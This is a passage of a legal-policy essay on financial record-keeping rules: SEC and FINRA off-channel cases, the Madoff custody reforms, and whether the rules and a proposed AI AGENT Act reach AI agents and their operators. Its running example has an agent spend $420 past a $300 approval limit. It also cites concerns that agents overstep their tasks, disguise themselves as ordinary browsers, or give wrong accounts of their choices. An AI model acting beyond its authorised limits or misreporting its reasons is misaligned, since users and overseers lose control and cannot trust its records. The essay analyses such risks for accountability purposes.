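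Morgan Stanley was one of the five, and its later case was worse. The SEC had asked it for emails in two investigations, one into share offerings and the other into research analysts. The SEC's *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2006) alleges that the bank repeatedly told investigators it had stopped overwriting tapes in January 2001, but continued until at least December 2002. It destroyed at least 200,000 emails. It also said it had no email tapes from 1999, started finding some in May 2004, and did not tell the SEC until late October. By then an anonymous tip had led the SEC to investigate. Without the tip, the SEC might never have learned what was missing, because it could not tell from the emails it had received.

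In 2016, FINRA fined 12 firms for keeping millions of records, and in some cases hundreds of millions, in systems that did not prevent alteration. Its announcement did not accuse anyone of altering a record. The law firm Carlton Fields' *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems* explains that the SEC had been worried about brokers who changed order tickets to conceal fraud.

Regulators then turned to off-channel communications, business messages that employees send by text or personal apps and the firm does not preserve. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes employees discussing securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm preserved none of those messages, and the supervisors responsible for enforcing its policies sent them too. The futures regulator, the CFTC (2021), also ordered JPMorgan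 to pay $75 million.

The SEC's staff next had other firms collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders. According to the SEC (2022), all 16 firms in the September 2022 settlement had the same problem, at levels up to senior executives. Eight of them paid $125 million each. Four of those eight, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup Global Markets (formerly Salomon Smith Barney), had also been among the five firms fined in 2002, and each paid about 76 times its earlier fine.

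The last big settlements came in January 2025. SIFMA counts over 90 cases and more than $2.2 billion in SEC penalties. Gibson Dunn gives the same sum but counts more than 100 firms. Both counts could be right, because one case can cover several affiliates. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* (2024), the CFTC had imposed a further $1.1 billion in penalties by September 2024.

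### What the SEC had to prove

For the main charge, the SEC had to show that someone at the firm sent or received a written message relating to the firm's "business as such" and that the firm did not keep it. It did not have to show that any customer had lost money, because a broker-dealer, unlike a trustee, commits a violation just by failing to keep a required record.

The firm's state of mind hardly mattered. In a footnote to *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024), the SEC relied on court decisions under which a firm acts "willfully" if it knows what it is doing. A firm that banned business texting and trained its staff every year could still break the rule if an employee ignored the policy. The firm had to preserve a business message even if the only copy was on an employee's own phone.

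The SEC usually also charged firms with failing to supervise. This charge depends on whether the firm acted reasonably, so a careful firm should in principle have a defence, which the Qatalyst case tested.

Qatalyst, a San Francisco broker-dealer, had told its staff since 2008 not to use personal texts for business. In 2017 it gave them a texting system that kept copies, and in 2020 it required firm-issued phones. Between 2012 and 2023 it disciplined at least 17 people for breaking its rules on electronic messages. The SEC's cases against other firms prompted Qatalyst to investigate itself. It found that some staff, including senior leaders, had still been using personal texts for business, and it reported this in March 2024. The SEC censured the firm but did not fine it. The SEC also found that Qatalyst had failed to supervise its staff, because it had not monitored them enough to ensure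 that its policies "were always being followed".

Canaccord and Regions also reported themselves but still paid $1.25 million and $750,000, which the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) describes as significantly less than they would otherwise have paid. Yet Alpaca and Focused Wealth Management, which the SEC did not credit with reporting themselves, paid less, at $400,000 and $325,000. The size of the firms may explain this, but the announcement gives no formula, so a firm deciding whether to report itself could not calculate how much it would save.

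A day before the Qatalyst case, the SEC settled with Atom Investors, an investment adviser that had also reported itself. Atom paid nothing and, unlike Qatalyst, did not have to admit anything. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the SEC's order did not explain why. An operator that finds a gap in its logs is more likely to report it if it knows in advance how much leniency it will get for doing so.

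### Did the missing messages matter?

The SEC argued that missing messages had damaged other investigations. JPMorgan admitted that it often did not search employees' personal devices when the SEC asked for documents, and that some evidence was permanently lost. The SEC's enforcement director said Atom's missing messages had "hampered" an investigation of someone else, according to InvestmentNews' *RIA firm charged by SEC for recordkeeping violations, avoids penalty*. The SEC said only that the 16 firms had "likely" deprived it of messages in various investigations.

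Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the approach on the day of the Qatalyst settlement. In a statement quoted in Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps*, they objected to the word "always" because it "equates reasonableness with perfection". They also argued that many texts have replaced spoken conversations, which firms never had to record. Uyeda later called the penalties "astonishing", according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*. The current Commission has said that the cases "identified no direct investor harm", as quoted in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association for investment funds.

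The lack of an identified victim does not show that no investor was harmed. If a banker arranged something improper by text and the text is gone, nobody can identify the investor who suffered. But the SEC also cannot show that the lost messages contained anything important, which makes a fine of $125 million harder to justify. Eight very different firms each paid exactly that amount, which suggests that the SEC did not base the fines on the damage each firm had done.

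Qatalyst's earlier efforts were among the SEC's stated reasons for not fining it, so SIFMA overstates its complaint that the SEC applied strict liability "without any credit given for good-faith efforts". But the efforts affected only the penalty. The SEC still found that Qatalyst had broken the rule and that its supervision was unreasonable, though Peirce and Uyeda have the better argument on supervision.

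A recent case shows a more concrete harm. In January 2026, FINRA fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 for failing to keep business texts. According to Global Relay's *Apex and SEC battle over firm's off-channel comms settlement*, some of the missing texts were needed in an arbitration, the private process that settles most disputes between brokers and their customers. Losing evidence needed in an arbitration is much closer to Dana's problem than a blocked federal investigation is.

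### Did firms change their behaviour?

Four of the five 2002 firms faced enforcement again, but that doesn't by itself show that fines don't work. The later cases concerned texts and personal accounts, and the SEC's announcements do not accuse those firms of overwriting their email again. The firms may well have fixed the old problem while their employees moved to a channel that the fix didn't cover. A rule for AI agents could fail in the same way if it named today's logs and operators then moved the decisions somewhere those logs didn't record.

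Qatalyst's internal investigation is direct evidence that fines against some firms led another to check its own phones. But Qatalyst's staff kept texting after the JPMorgan case made headlines, which is evidence that enforcement had a limited effect.

The clearest change is that firms keep more records. In a letter with data from its members, SIFMA (2026) reports that firms often see deleting messages as far riskier than storing them. Most of the investment advisers that responded keep between 96,000 and 1 million communications a day, and one keeps about 8 million emails a day plus 70,000 Zoom and Teams messages. SIFMA wants looser rules, so it has a reason to stress the burden. But the incentive it describes is real, because a firm might pay millions for a missing message and nothing for keeping a useless one.

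None of this shows whether employees now text less about business. Measuring that would require comparing samples of phones from before and after 2021. The SEC's announcements describe such samples with words like "pervasive" and "widespread" but give no rates, although its staff had access to the messages.

### SEC v. Arete

The big off-channel cases ended in settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the SEC was reading its rule correctly. That changed in February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a record-keeping charge against the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management. Choe and Patrone (2026) describe the ruling in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

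The SEC alleges that Arete's representatives recommended shares in an oil and gas venture outside the firm's business, without disclosing what they earned from it, and used texts to conceal their sales pitches. The venture turned out to be a fraud. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" in the record-keeping rule was unconstitutionally vague, that no court had interpreted it, and that the SEC had stretched it to cover texts through headline-grabbing settlements. It also cited SEC Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda.

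The judge was not persuaded. The opinion reproduces one of the text exchanges, and the judge found that the messages covered customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, all plainly part of a broker's business. It was no excuse that many firms had the same problem. Although Peirce and Uyeda had themselves concluded that the rules needed modernizing, the judge wrote that "the rules say what they say" until that happens.

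The judge also let the SEC pursue two of the representatives for helping Arete break the rule. They knew that the firm banned texting and allegedly texted to avoid its review, so the judge inferred that they knew the firm would not keep the messages.

The ruling came early in the case, when a judge generally has to take the SEC's allegations as true, and it does not bind other courts. It also concerned texts about selling investments to customers, which fall within any sensible reading of the phrase, so it doesn't help much with a less clear message such as "running late for the client call".

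### Plans to rewrite the rule

As of March 2026, the SEC had brought no similar settlements since January 2025, though it kept the record-keeping charge against Arete when it could have dropped it. In 2026 Commissioner Peirce called the earlier cases an example of "what the agency should not be doing on enforcement", according to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*. But the SEC has not reopened the old settlements. Apex Clearing, which says the SEC gave other firms lighter terms for similar conduct, argued its challenge before a federal appeals court in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Apex Spar Over Off-Channel Communications Sweep Settlement* (2026). FINRA has continued to bring smaller cases, including one that led to an $850,000 fine for Ally Invest in 2025.

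SIFMA has proposed a replacement rule that would drop the phrase "business as such" and cover only written messages that deal substantively with the firm's securities business. According to Gibson Dunn, the messages would have to be sent to customers or between registered staff (people who must register to do securities work). The proposal would exclude scheduling notes, emoji reactions, unsolicited incoming messages, and the inputs and outputs of AI tools. It also includes a safe harbour, under which a firm with reasonable policies for keeping the required messages would not be presumed to have a bad record-keeping system just because one was missing. ICI and the Investment Adviser Association want a safe harbour for investment advisers too.

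The narrower scope would solve a real problem for a bank but would be a poor model for AI agents. Suppose the operator's app asks Dana to approve the $420 booking and Dana taps a thumbs-up. That reaction is the authorisation, and SIFMA's list would exclude it. If Dana then sends an unprompted message to cancel, an operator could call it an unsolicited incoming message. A broker's order ticket would still record the order, so these gaps matter less for SIFMA's members than for an operator with no equivalent of a ticket.

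The SEC put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". By late November there was no sign that the SEC had published either proposal, so it is unclear how far it will go towards SIFMA's version. Carolyn Rietig of the law firm Reed Smith reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has told a House committee he wants more uniform retention standards. Gibson Dunn expects some resistance inside the agency, which finished its last overhaul of the rule only in 2022.

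Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, think large fines are unlikely under the current administration, but they warn firms to plan for one that enforces the rules more aggressively. Messages that a firm discards in 2026 would still be missing from its records then.

### Madoff's records were complete and false

In all of these cases the records were missing, late or badly stored. Bernard Madoff's firm, a registered broker-dealer, by contrast had plenty of records, and customers of its money-management business regularly received trade confirmations and account statements. But Madoff's staff invented the trades, using share prices from days that had already passed. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

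Madoff's false records were consistent with one another because the same people wrote them all, but they didn't match records kept by others. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that Madoff's documents for one day in January 2005 showed more than $2.5 billion in large-company shares. The central depository, which holds shares on behalf of brokers, had less than $18 million of those shares in the firm's account. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators the account number and expected them to discover the fraud within days, but they never followed up on it.

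Stricter storage would only have preserved the invented trades, and an examiner checking for missing confirmations would have found none.

The SEC responded in December 2009 by amending its custody rule, which covers investment advisers that hold clients' money or can withdraw it. The adviser must now have good reason to believe that a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or broker, sends a statement directly to each client at least every quarter. An adviser that also sends its own statements must urge clients to compare the two. Previously, an adviser could send the only statement itself if it accepted a surprise examination each year.

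Many advisers must now undergo surprise examinations, in which an independent accountant verifies the clients' money and securities. The accountant chooses when to arrive, and the timing must vary from year to year. The accountant must report any material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. Advisers are exempt if their only access to clients' money is the power to deduct their own fees.

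The SEC let advisers continue to act as their own custodians, roughly as Madoff had, but required them to use an accountant that the US audit regulator inspects regularly and to obtain a yearly report on their controls. Madoff's auditor had been a tiny suburban practice whose accountant later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

### What a rule for operators could borrow

A legislature that wants to fine operators for missing records should first list the records. The SEC did this well for order tickets but badly for communications, which nearly all of the recent disputes have been about. For Dana's trip, the list could be short: the spending limits in force, every payment, and, for each payment above the limit, the approval request, the answer (a thumbs-up would count), and the time of each.

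A list like this also makes missing records easier to spot. The SEC had to go through people's phones because a deleted text leaves no trace in the firm's other files, whereas a payment also appears in the card company's records. If the card company has a record of a $420 charge and the operator has no matching approval, an examiner can find the gap in minutes without reading any of Dana's conversations.

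Strict liability would be fairer for these records than it was for bank employees' texts. A bank can't watch every employee's phone, but an operator writes the software that makes the booking and can make it save the approval before it pays. A safe harbour for honest failures would still make sense, for example when a server loses an hour of data despite proper back-ups, but it should not cover an operator that never built a field for approvals.

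The operator would still be writing the list of its own agent's actions, and the Madoff case showed that a regulator learns little from such a list alone. The custody rule's solution would be easy to apply to the money. Whichever company holds Dana's $1,000 could send its own statement of what it paid and to whom directly to her, not through the operator.

Approvals are harder to check because no bank or depository has a copy. An accountant on a surprise visit could take a random sample of recent bookings above the customers' limits, get the amounts from the card company, and ask the customers whether they had approved them. The visits would need to be frequent, since few people will remember six months later what they approved on a phone.

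## Do the securities rules reach AI agents and their operators?

The securities rules can apply directly when an AI agent trades shares, though they don't cover Dana's hotel booking. Suppose Dana puts another $1,000 into a brokerage account, lets an agent invest it, and again tells it to ask before any single purchase above $300. The agent buys $420 of one company's shares, and Dana says it never asked. If the broker runs the agent, the broker's record-keeping duties apply, though lawyers disagree about how much of the agent's activity those duties cover. If Dana connects another company's agent to the account, that company may have no such duties unless it has to register as a broker or an investment adviser.

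The first situation is becoming common. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs is building agents with Anthropic to account for trades and take on new clients. The bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins.

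### Are prompts and outputs business communications?

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep communications relating to its "business as such". As of July 2026, according to Saurack, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether these include prompts to an AI model or the model's replies.

Diamond and Sheridan illustrate the problem with a compliance officer who asks his personal version of ChatGPT to write the firm's procedure for reviewing employees' own trades. The procedure lacks some key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept no record of the exchange.

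The firm could argue that the officer was just operating software. Someone who types a query into a database or a formula into a spreadsheet isn't communicating with anybody, and a prompt arguably differs only because it is in ordinary English. The more persuasive answer is that the exchange served the same purpose as an email. If the officer had asked a colleague to draft the procedure, the firm would have had a hard time arguing that the request and the reply were not communications. A weaker answer is that the prompt goes to an outside company whose employees may read it. Diamond and Sheridan support this with OpenAI's terms, which let it use content to improve its services, and with *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 ruling that material from an AI system was not privileged. But a spreadsheet in the cloud is also on another company's servers, and nobody treats each formula as a communication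 with that company.

The firm might still argue that drafting a compliance procedure is not part of its "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule since 1961, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). In 2001 the SEC said that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it. That test is hard to apply to a prompt, which may contain a customer's order but be read only by a program. In *SEC v. Arete*, the broker-dealer argued, among other things, that it did not have to keep texts about compliance matters, but it failed to get the charge dismissed. An agent that picks shares for customers raises no such doubt, because buying and selling for customers is a broker's main business.

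A narrower argument depends on the rule's wording, which covers communications "including inter-office memoranda". These are often one-sided because nobody has to reply to them. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that by naming memoranda, the SEC may have left out every other one-sided document, such as a prompt. But drafters normally use "including" to introduce examples, not a complete list. A saved chat about how to supervise employees also looks a lot like a memorandum.

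Keeping the chat would serve the rule's purpose, because an examiner could read it to see whether the officer had thought about the procedure or had accepted whatever ChatGPT wrote. But a record's usefulness to examiners can't be enough for the rule to require it. Recordings of every phone call would also help examiners, and the rule doesn't generally require broker-dealers to record calls.

Whether AI output is a record probably depends on what other records the firm has. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among lawyers and a record-keeping specialist, Craparo says AI output may be a record if it is evidence that the firm carried out a compliance process. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record.

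### What FINRA and SIFMA want

Chatbots that talk to customers are a clearer case. Firms are responsible for the messages they send out, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them, according to FINRA guidance that Diamond and Sheridan quote. FINRA took the same position on the content of messages to the public in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024). Firms must also keep records of what they tell investors through interactive platforms. Diamond and Sheridan think this guidance supports keeping employees' prompts too, but that is a stretch, because the guidance concerns what a firm tells the public and employees' prompts don't go to the public.

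Saurack sees firms moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and advises them to do so by default when customer information is involved. Diana thinks most firms capture what customers see but risk not capturing internal uses, because their lawyers don't want to block the use of AI. Neither gives figures. Some firms compromise by keeping employees' chats for longer in ordinary Microsoft 365 storage, without moving them to the protected archive used for required records. These firms will at least have the chats if a regulator later decides they were records.

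SIFMA says in a footnote that it wants AI inputs and outputs excluded because they are not communications between natural persons. The exclusion makes sense when an employee uses AI to polish an email, since the firm would still have to keep any email it sent a customer about a trade.

But SIFMA's draft rule would exclude much more than that. It covers messages with customers only if they are between staff who must register and customers or their "natural person agents". If a broker's chatbot told Dana that a share was safe, no registered employee would have taken part, so the draft would not require the broker to keep the conversation. If Dana's own AI agent wrote to a human broker, the message might not count either, because software is not a natural person. SIFMA says that firms could still choose to keep more for supervision, but that would do little to help a customer whose broker had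 chosen not to.

Sidley reports that the SEC has labelled its planned changes to the rule "deregulatory". The SEC is therefore more likely to narrow the definition than to expand it to include prompts.

### Orders are easier than conversations

This uncertainty does not affect a broker's duty to make an order ticket, with its times and any discretionary mark. The order triggers that duty, whether an employee or a program chose the shares. SIFMA's draft would not change the duty, because it amends only the provision on communications.

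If Dana's broker ran the agent that bought the $420 of shares, its duties would be roughly as follows.

| What the agent's work produced | Must the broker keep it? |
|---|---|
| The order, with its terms and times | Yes, on the order ticket |
| The fact that the firm used discretion | Yes, on the order ticket |
| Dana's grant of authority, with the $300 limit | Yes, as evidence of discretionary authority |
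| A request for Dana's approval, and the reply | Very probably, as communications with a customer |
| The tool call that submitted the order | The details of the order, yes; the rest is unsettled |
| Tool calls that looked up prices or news | Unsettled |
| Prompts and outputs in which the agent compared shares | Unsettled |

Dana could win the argument about approval with a $420 ticket marked discretionary, a written limit of $300 and no request for approval. The last three rows aren't needed for that, but they matter if Dana's complaint is that the shares were a bad choice.

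For that complaint, a different rule, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, may push the broker to keep some of the agent's reasoning. It requires a broker-dealer that recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in the customer's best interest. The broker must be able to show that it considered the costs, the customer's circumstances and the reasonable alternatives, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). The law firm therefore advises brokers to document any AI output that influences a recommendation, and warns that blaming the AI is not a defence.

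Debevoise also suggests that employees write down their reasons for following an AI tool's advice, but admits that people will struggle to review such advice before the opportunity has passed. If an agent buys within seconds, no employee has any reasons to write down. The firm using the agent would have only the agent's outputs, and a model's explanation of its choice can be wrong.

BNY assigns each digital employee a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. A broker could name such a manager as the natural person with discretion over Dana's account, although the manager might learn of a purchase only after the agent had made it.

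### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA publishes an annual oversight report that suggests practices to its members. The December 2025 edition was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Those risks include agents that go beyond their assigned task and actions that are difficult to audit, according to the consultancy iason. FINRA said firms "may want to consider" steps such as restricting what agents can reach and tracking what they do (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). In January 2026 FINRA asked firms to describe how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

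The next report, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. According to Almazora, FINRA warns that "limited auditability" can make agents riskier when they complete tasks with little or no human checking. FINRA suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. A firm that followed this last suggestion could not let its agent buy shares for Dana.

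These are still suggestions, so a firm doesn't break a rule just by ignoring them. Saurack says FINRA has indicated that firms should expect further guidance and eventually rules on AI in customer communications and supervision, but it had not started writing any by July.

### Customers who bring their own agents

Retail brokers have started to let customers connect agents that other companies run. Robinhood opened its customers' accounts to AI agents less than a month before lawmakers wrote to the SEC about the practice, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. In their letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats describe disclaimers in which the brokers say they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and warn that an agent may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information. The lawmakers expect agents to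 move from shares into options, cryptocurrency and futures.

Several of the 13 questions in the letter concern records. The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had required or recommended transaction logs, approval procedures and limits on order size. They asked whether a broker's duties, including recordkeeping, change when a customer uses a third party's agent. They also asked when an agent's developer must register, and whether the provider must keep records of the agent's trades and recommendations.

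They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August. The SEC may have replied privately, and it had no obligation to reply because the letter was a request from members of the minority party.

SEC Chairman Atkins gave a partial answer in May, when he said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". This principle is easy to apply if the broker builds the agent. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it is unclear who has deployed the tool when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two.

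In that case, the broker would still have to make a ticket for the $420 order, because it received an order for Dana's account, but the ticket could be misleading. It would show that the customer had entered the order electronically, and it would have no discretionary mark, because the broker had not chosen the shares. Unless the broker's system identified orders from agents, the ticket would look as if Dana had picked the shares and placed the order herself. The $300 limit and any request for approval would be in the operator's files, which the broker may never see.

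### When would the operator have to register?

The operator would have its own securities record-keeping duties if it were a broker or an investment adviser. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as anyone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". The Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser, with some exceptions, as anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A registered adviser must keep communications about its advice for five years, while a broker-dealer must keep its communications for three. Debevoise thinks agentic tools could meet either definition, depending on what they do.

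Suppose first that the agent only suggests shares and Dana places the order. The operator is probably not a broker, although Sidley notes that the SEC has historically read "effecting" broadly enough that it could cover activities some way removed from the sale. The operator looks more like an adviser. If Dana pays a monthly fee for a product sold as an investing assistant, the operator is being paid to advise on securities, and that seems to be its business. A company whose general chatbot happens to answer a question about shares can more plausibly say that investment advice isn't its business.

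Now suppose the agent chooses the shares and sends the order through Dana's brokerage account. The operator can argue that Dana's registered broker effects the transaction and that the operator only supplies software through which Dana gives instructions. That argument is good for a program that buys $50 of the same fund every month on Dana's instructions, but much weaker for an agent that decides what to buy and when. The operator of such an agent may well be an adviser too, because the agent makes the choice that an adviser would otherwise recommend.

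Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reprints an SEC staff statement, dated 13 April, that gives some idea of when the securities rules might apply. The staff said it would not object if the providers of certain interfaces operated without registering as brokers. These interfaces turn a user's instructions into commands for trading crypto asset securities from a wallet the user controls. To qualify, the provider must not recommend investments, exercise discretion over trades, handle the user's money, or take or route orders.

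Dana's agent exercises discretion and sends orders, so the staff's statement would not protect its operator even if it covered ordinary shares. This doesn't prove that the operator is a broker, because the staff described only what it would tolerate.

The staff also said keeping books and records "may be helpful" to a provider that wants to show it met the conditions. Similarly, an operator that claims its agent acts only on the customer's instructions would have trouble proving it didn't need to register if it had no log of those instructions.

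The case for registration is strongest if the operator of such an agent is also paid per trade. The SEC has long treated per-trade pay as a "hallmark" of a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). Such pay gives the operator a reason to make the agent trade too much. At $2 a trade, an agent that made five trades a day would earn its operator $200 over 20 trading days, a fifth of Dana's $1,000. With a flat monthly fee, the operator would gain nothing from extra trades.

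But the April statement allows providers to charge for each transaction, as long as the charge is fixed and doesn't depend on which product the user buys or where the trade takes place. It prohibits payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays for customers' orders. In the staff's view, pay per trade does not by itself make someone a broker. The operator's role matters more, and an operator that both chooses the trades and earns more from each one has a much weaker case that it isn't a broker than the provider of an interface does.

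The law here may soon change. The law firm Dechert calls the April statement a meaningful but temporary change in the SEC's approach, and the staff will withdraw it after five years unless the Commission acts sooner. SIFMA objects that the statement departs from the longstanding definition of a broker and wants a formal rule instead, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Replace Crypto "User Interface" Staff Statement*. SIFMA is right that a change this large deserves public comment, though its members have to register and so have an interest in keeping unregistered competitors out. Atkins also said in his May speech that the SEC should revisit the definition of a broker, but he was talking about blockchain markets. Sidley reports that the agency is separately considering a rule on "finders", people who bring buyers and sellers together without completing the sale. Such a rule might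 also help operators whose agents only make introductions or suggestions.

Registration would put the duty to keep records on the operator, the company that knows about Dana's $300 limit. If the operator were a broker, it would also have to join FINRA and meet many other obligations, which is a lot to ask of a start-up whose customers invest $1,000 at a time. The SEC could get part of the benefit with less burden through the brokers that take the orders, which already have to make a ticket for each one. It could require them to accept orders from outside agents only if the agent identifies itself and indicates whether the customer approved that order, and to record both facts on the ticket. The broker would still have to rely on the operator's statement about the approval, but that statement would be on record before Dana complained.

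## What do laws written for AI require of operators and principals?

The securities rules don't cover Dana's hotel booking, and agency and trust law cover it only by argument or analogy. Legislators have started to write rules for AI. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would require many consumer agents to keep records and show them to their users, but Congress has not passed it. The EU's AI Act is law and sets a minimum retention period, but its logging duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and would probably not apply to an agent that books hotels.

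### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced it in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill's official record lists no other sponsor and shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

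The introduced bill is 25 pages long, as was the June draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analysed the bill after its introduction, describes the same main provisions. Individual clauses may still have changed, so the exact wording of the duties is best attributed to the draft.

The bill mainly aims to increase competition. The largest online platforms would have to admit other companies' agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who could shop there with her own agent instead of Amazon's Alexa. Such an agent might have access to her email and credit cards, so Warner wants it to behave "in a fiduciary-like manner" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *A Framework for America's AI Future*,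 2026). The duty to keep records is one of several that follow from this standard.

### Which agents would it cover?

The draft bill covers "custodial user agents", which are software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Any company that operates or offers such an agent is its "provider", so Dana's operator could be one.

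Whether the bill would cover Dana's agent depends on where she lets it shop. It would if she authorised the agent to use a travel site with 60 million US customers, but if the agent could deal only with small hotels directly, the operator would owe her nothing under the bill. Many agents book both ways. The record-keeping duty extends to all "actions taken on the user's behalf", so a covered agent's records would arguably have to include a booking on a small hotel's own website too.

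Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and visits a platform as if it were the user. The bill has agents enter through a separate interface that the platform maintains, and makes registration a condition of using it. An operator might therefore avoid registering by sending its agent to the normal website. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a broader rule under which only registered agents could act on large platforms at all. A platform could block an unregistered agent only after detecting it, and some agents identify themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

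### What would the operator have to record?

A covered agent would have to "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and make them available to the user on request. The operator would therefore have to log the $420 booking as it happened, rather than assemble a record after Dana complained, as the father in *Jimenez v. Lee* did with his old cheques. Dana could also see the log by asking for it, whereas a broker's customer has no right under the SEC's record-keeping rules to see the order ticket.

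But the duty covers actions, and the dispute is about something the agent may not have done. The booking is an action, and a message asking Dana for approval probably is too, but her reply and her $300 limit are not actions of the agent. If the operator gave Dana a list of actions with no approval request on it, she couldn't tell whether the agent never asked or the operator doesn't log such messages. The definition helps a little, because her authorisation has to be "documented", but the draft doesn't specify who must keep the document.

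Operators would mostly decide for themselves what each entry contains. According to a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of exercises on AI evidence, an operator may log a tool call with or without its details, and may or may not note which version of the model answered. The operator may also store only one request in a hundred, which is reasonable for monitoring a service but useless to a customer whose booking wasn't stored. The bill would probably rule out sampling, since the agent must record its actions, but it would allow entries with very little detail.

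The essay later calls an agent's log the first draft of its operator's defence. The critique is right to reject the implied motive of self-protection. Engineers usually make these choices to save money or speed up the service, though the choices can still leave Dana without evidence.

The draft also places the duty on the software, which can't pay a fine. The provider's own duty is to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against it. A provider that took such measures but lost one log might not have broken its own duty, while a broker that lost one order ticket would have broken the rule. Another clause seems stricter because it requires the regulator to write rules for removing a provider from the register if its agent has violated a duty, with no mention of a pattern.

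### Deletion and waiver

The record-keeping duty has an exception for records the user has "previously directed" the agent to delete. Warner's office describes this as an exception to handing records over, but the wording could also cover keeping them.

The exception doesn't distinguish a specific instruction, such as clearing an old chat, from a standing setting. Suppose Dana turns on "delete activity after 30 days" when she signs up in April. If she disputes a June booking in August, the operator can say she directed the deletion of the records.

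The exception is more troubling when the user is spending someone else's money. If a son uses an agent to pay for his mother's care from her savings, he is the user and can have the records deleted. His mother would have no right to them under the bill.

An operator could not rely on its terms to delete records, because under the draft bill nobody can waive or limit the duties "by contract, by terms of service, or by any form of user consent". A clause that made the activity page Dana's only record would fail if the page left out some of the agent's actions. Agency and trust law both allow some waivers of this kind, so the bill would protect Dana better than either.

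It is less clear when a direction to delete becomes a forbidden waiver. If Dana presses a button after a trip, that looks like a direction, but a default setting she never noticed looks like a waiver. Regulations could settle the cases in between.

The draft's privacy duty may give operators another reason to delete logs early, because it bars an agent from retaining user data for any "secondary commercial purpose". If the operator kept Dana's log for two years in case she sued, she or the regulator could argue that preparing for a lawsuit was such a purpose. A fixed retention period would remove that doubt.

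### Passing the job to another agent

Dana's agent would need her "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation to have another company's agent find the hotel. The second agent would have to be subject to the same duties as the first, so each would keep records and Dana could ask for both sets. The draft doesn't explain how those duties would bind a second company that the bill doesn't already cover. Presumably the first operator would need a contract with that company.

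The draft also doesn't define what counts as transferring authority. The restriction covers transfers to an AI system "operated by another entity", and most operators rely on a model from another company. Sending a prompt to that model probably doesn't transfer authority, because the operator's own software still makes the booking. On a stricter reading, most operators would need each user's specific consent to the model they use.

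### Registration and enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would keep the register of providers. It could let providers register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration.

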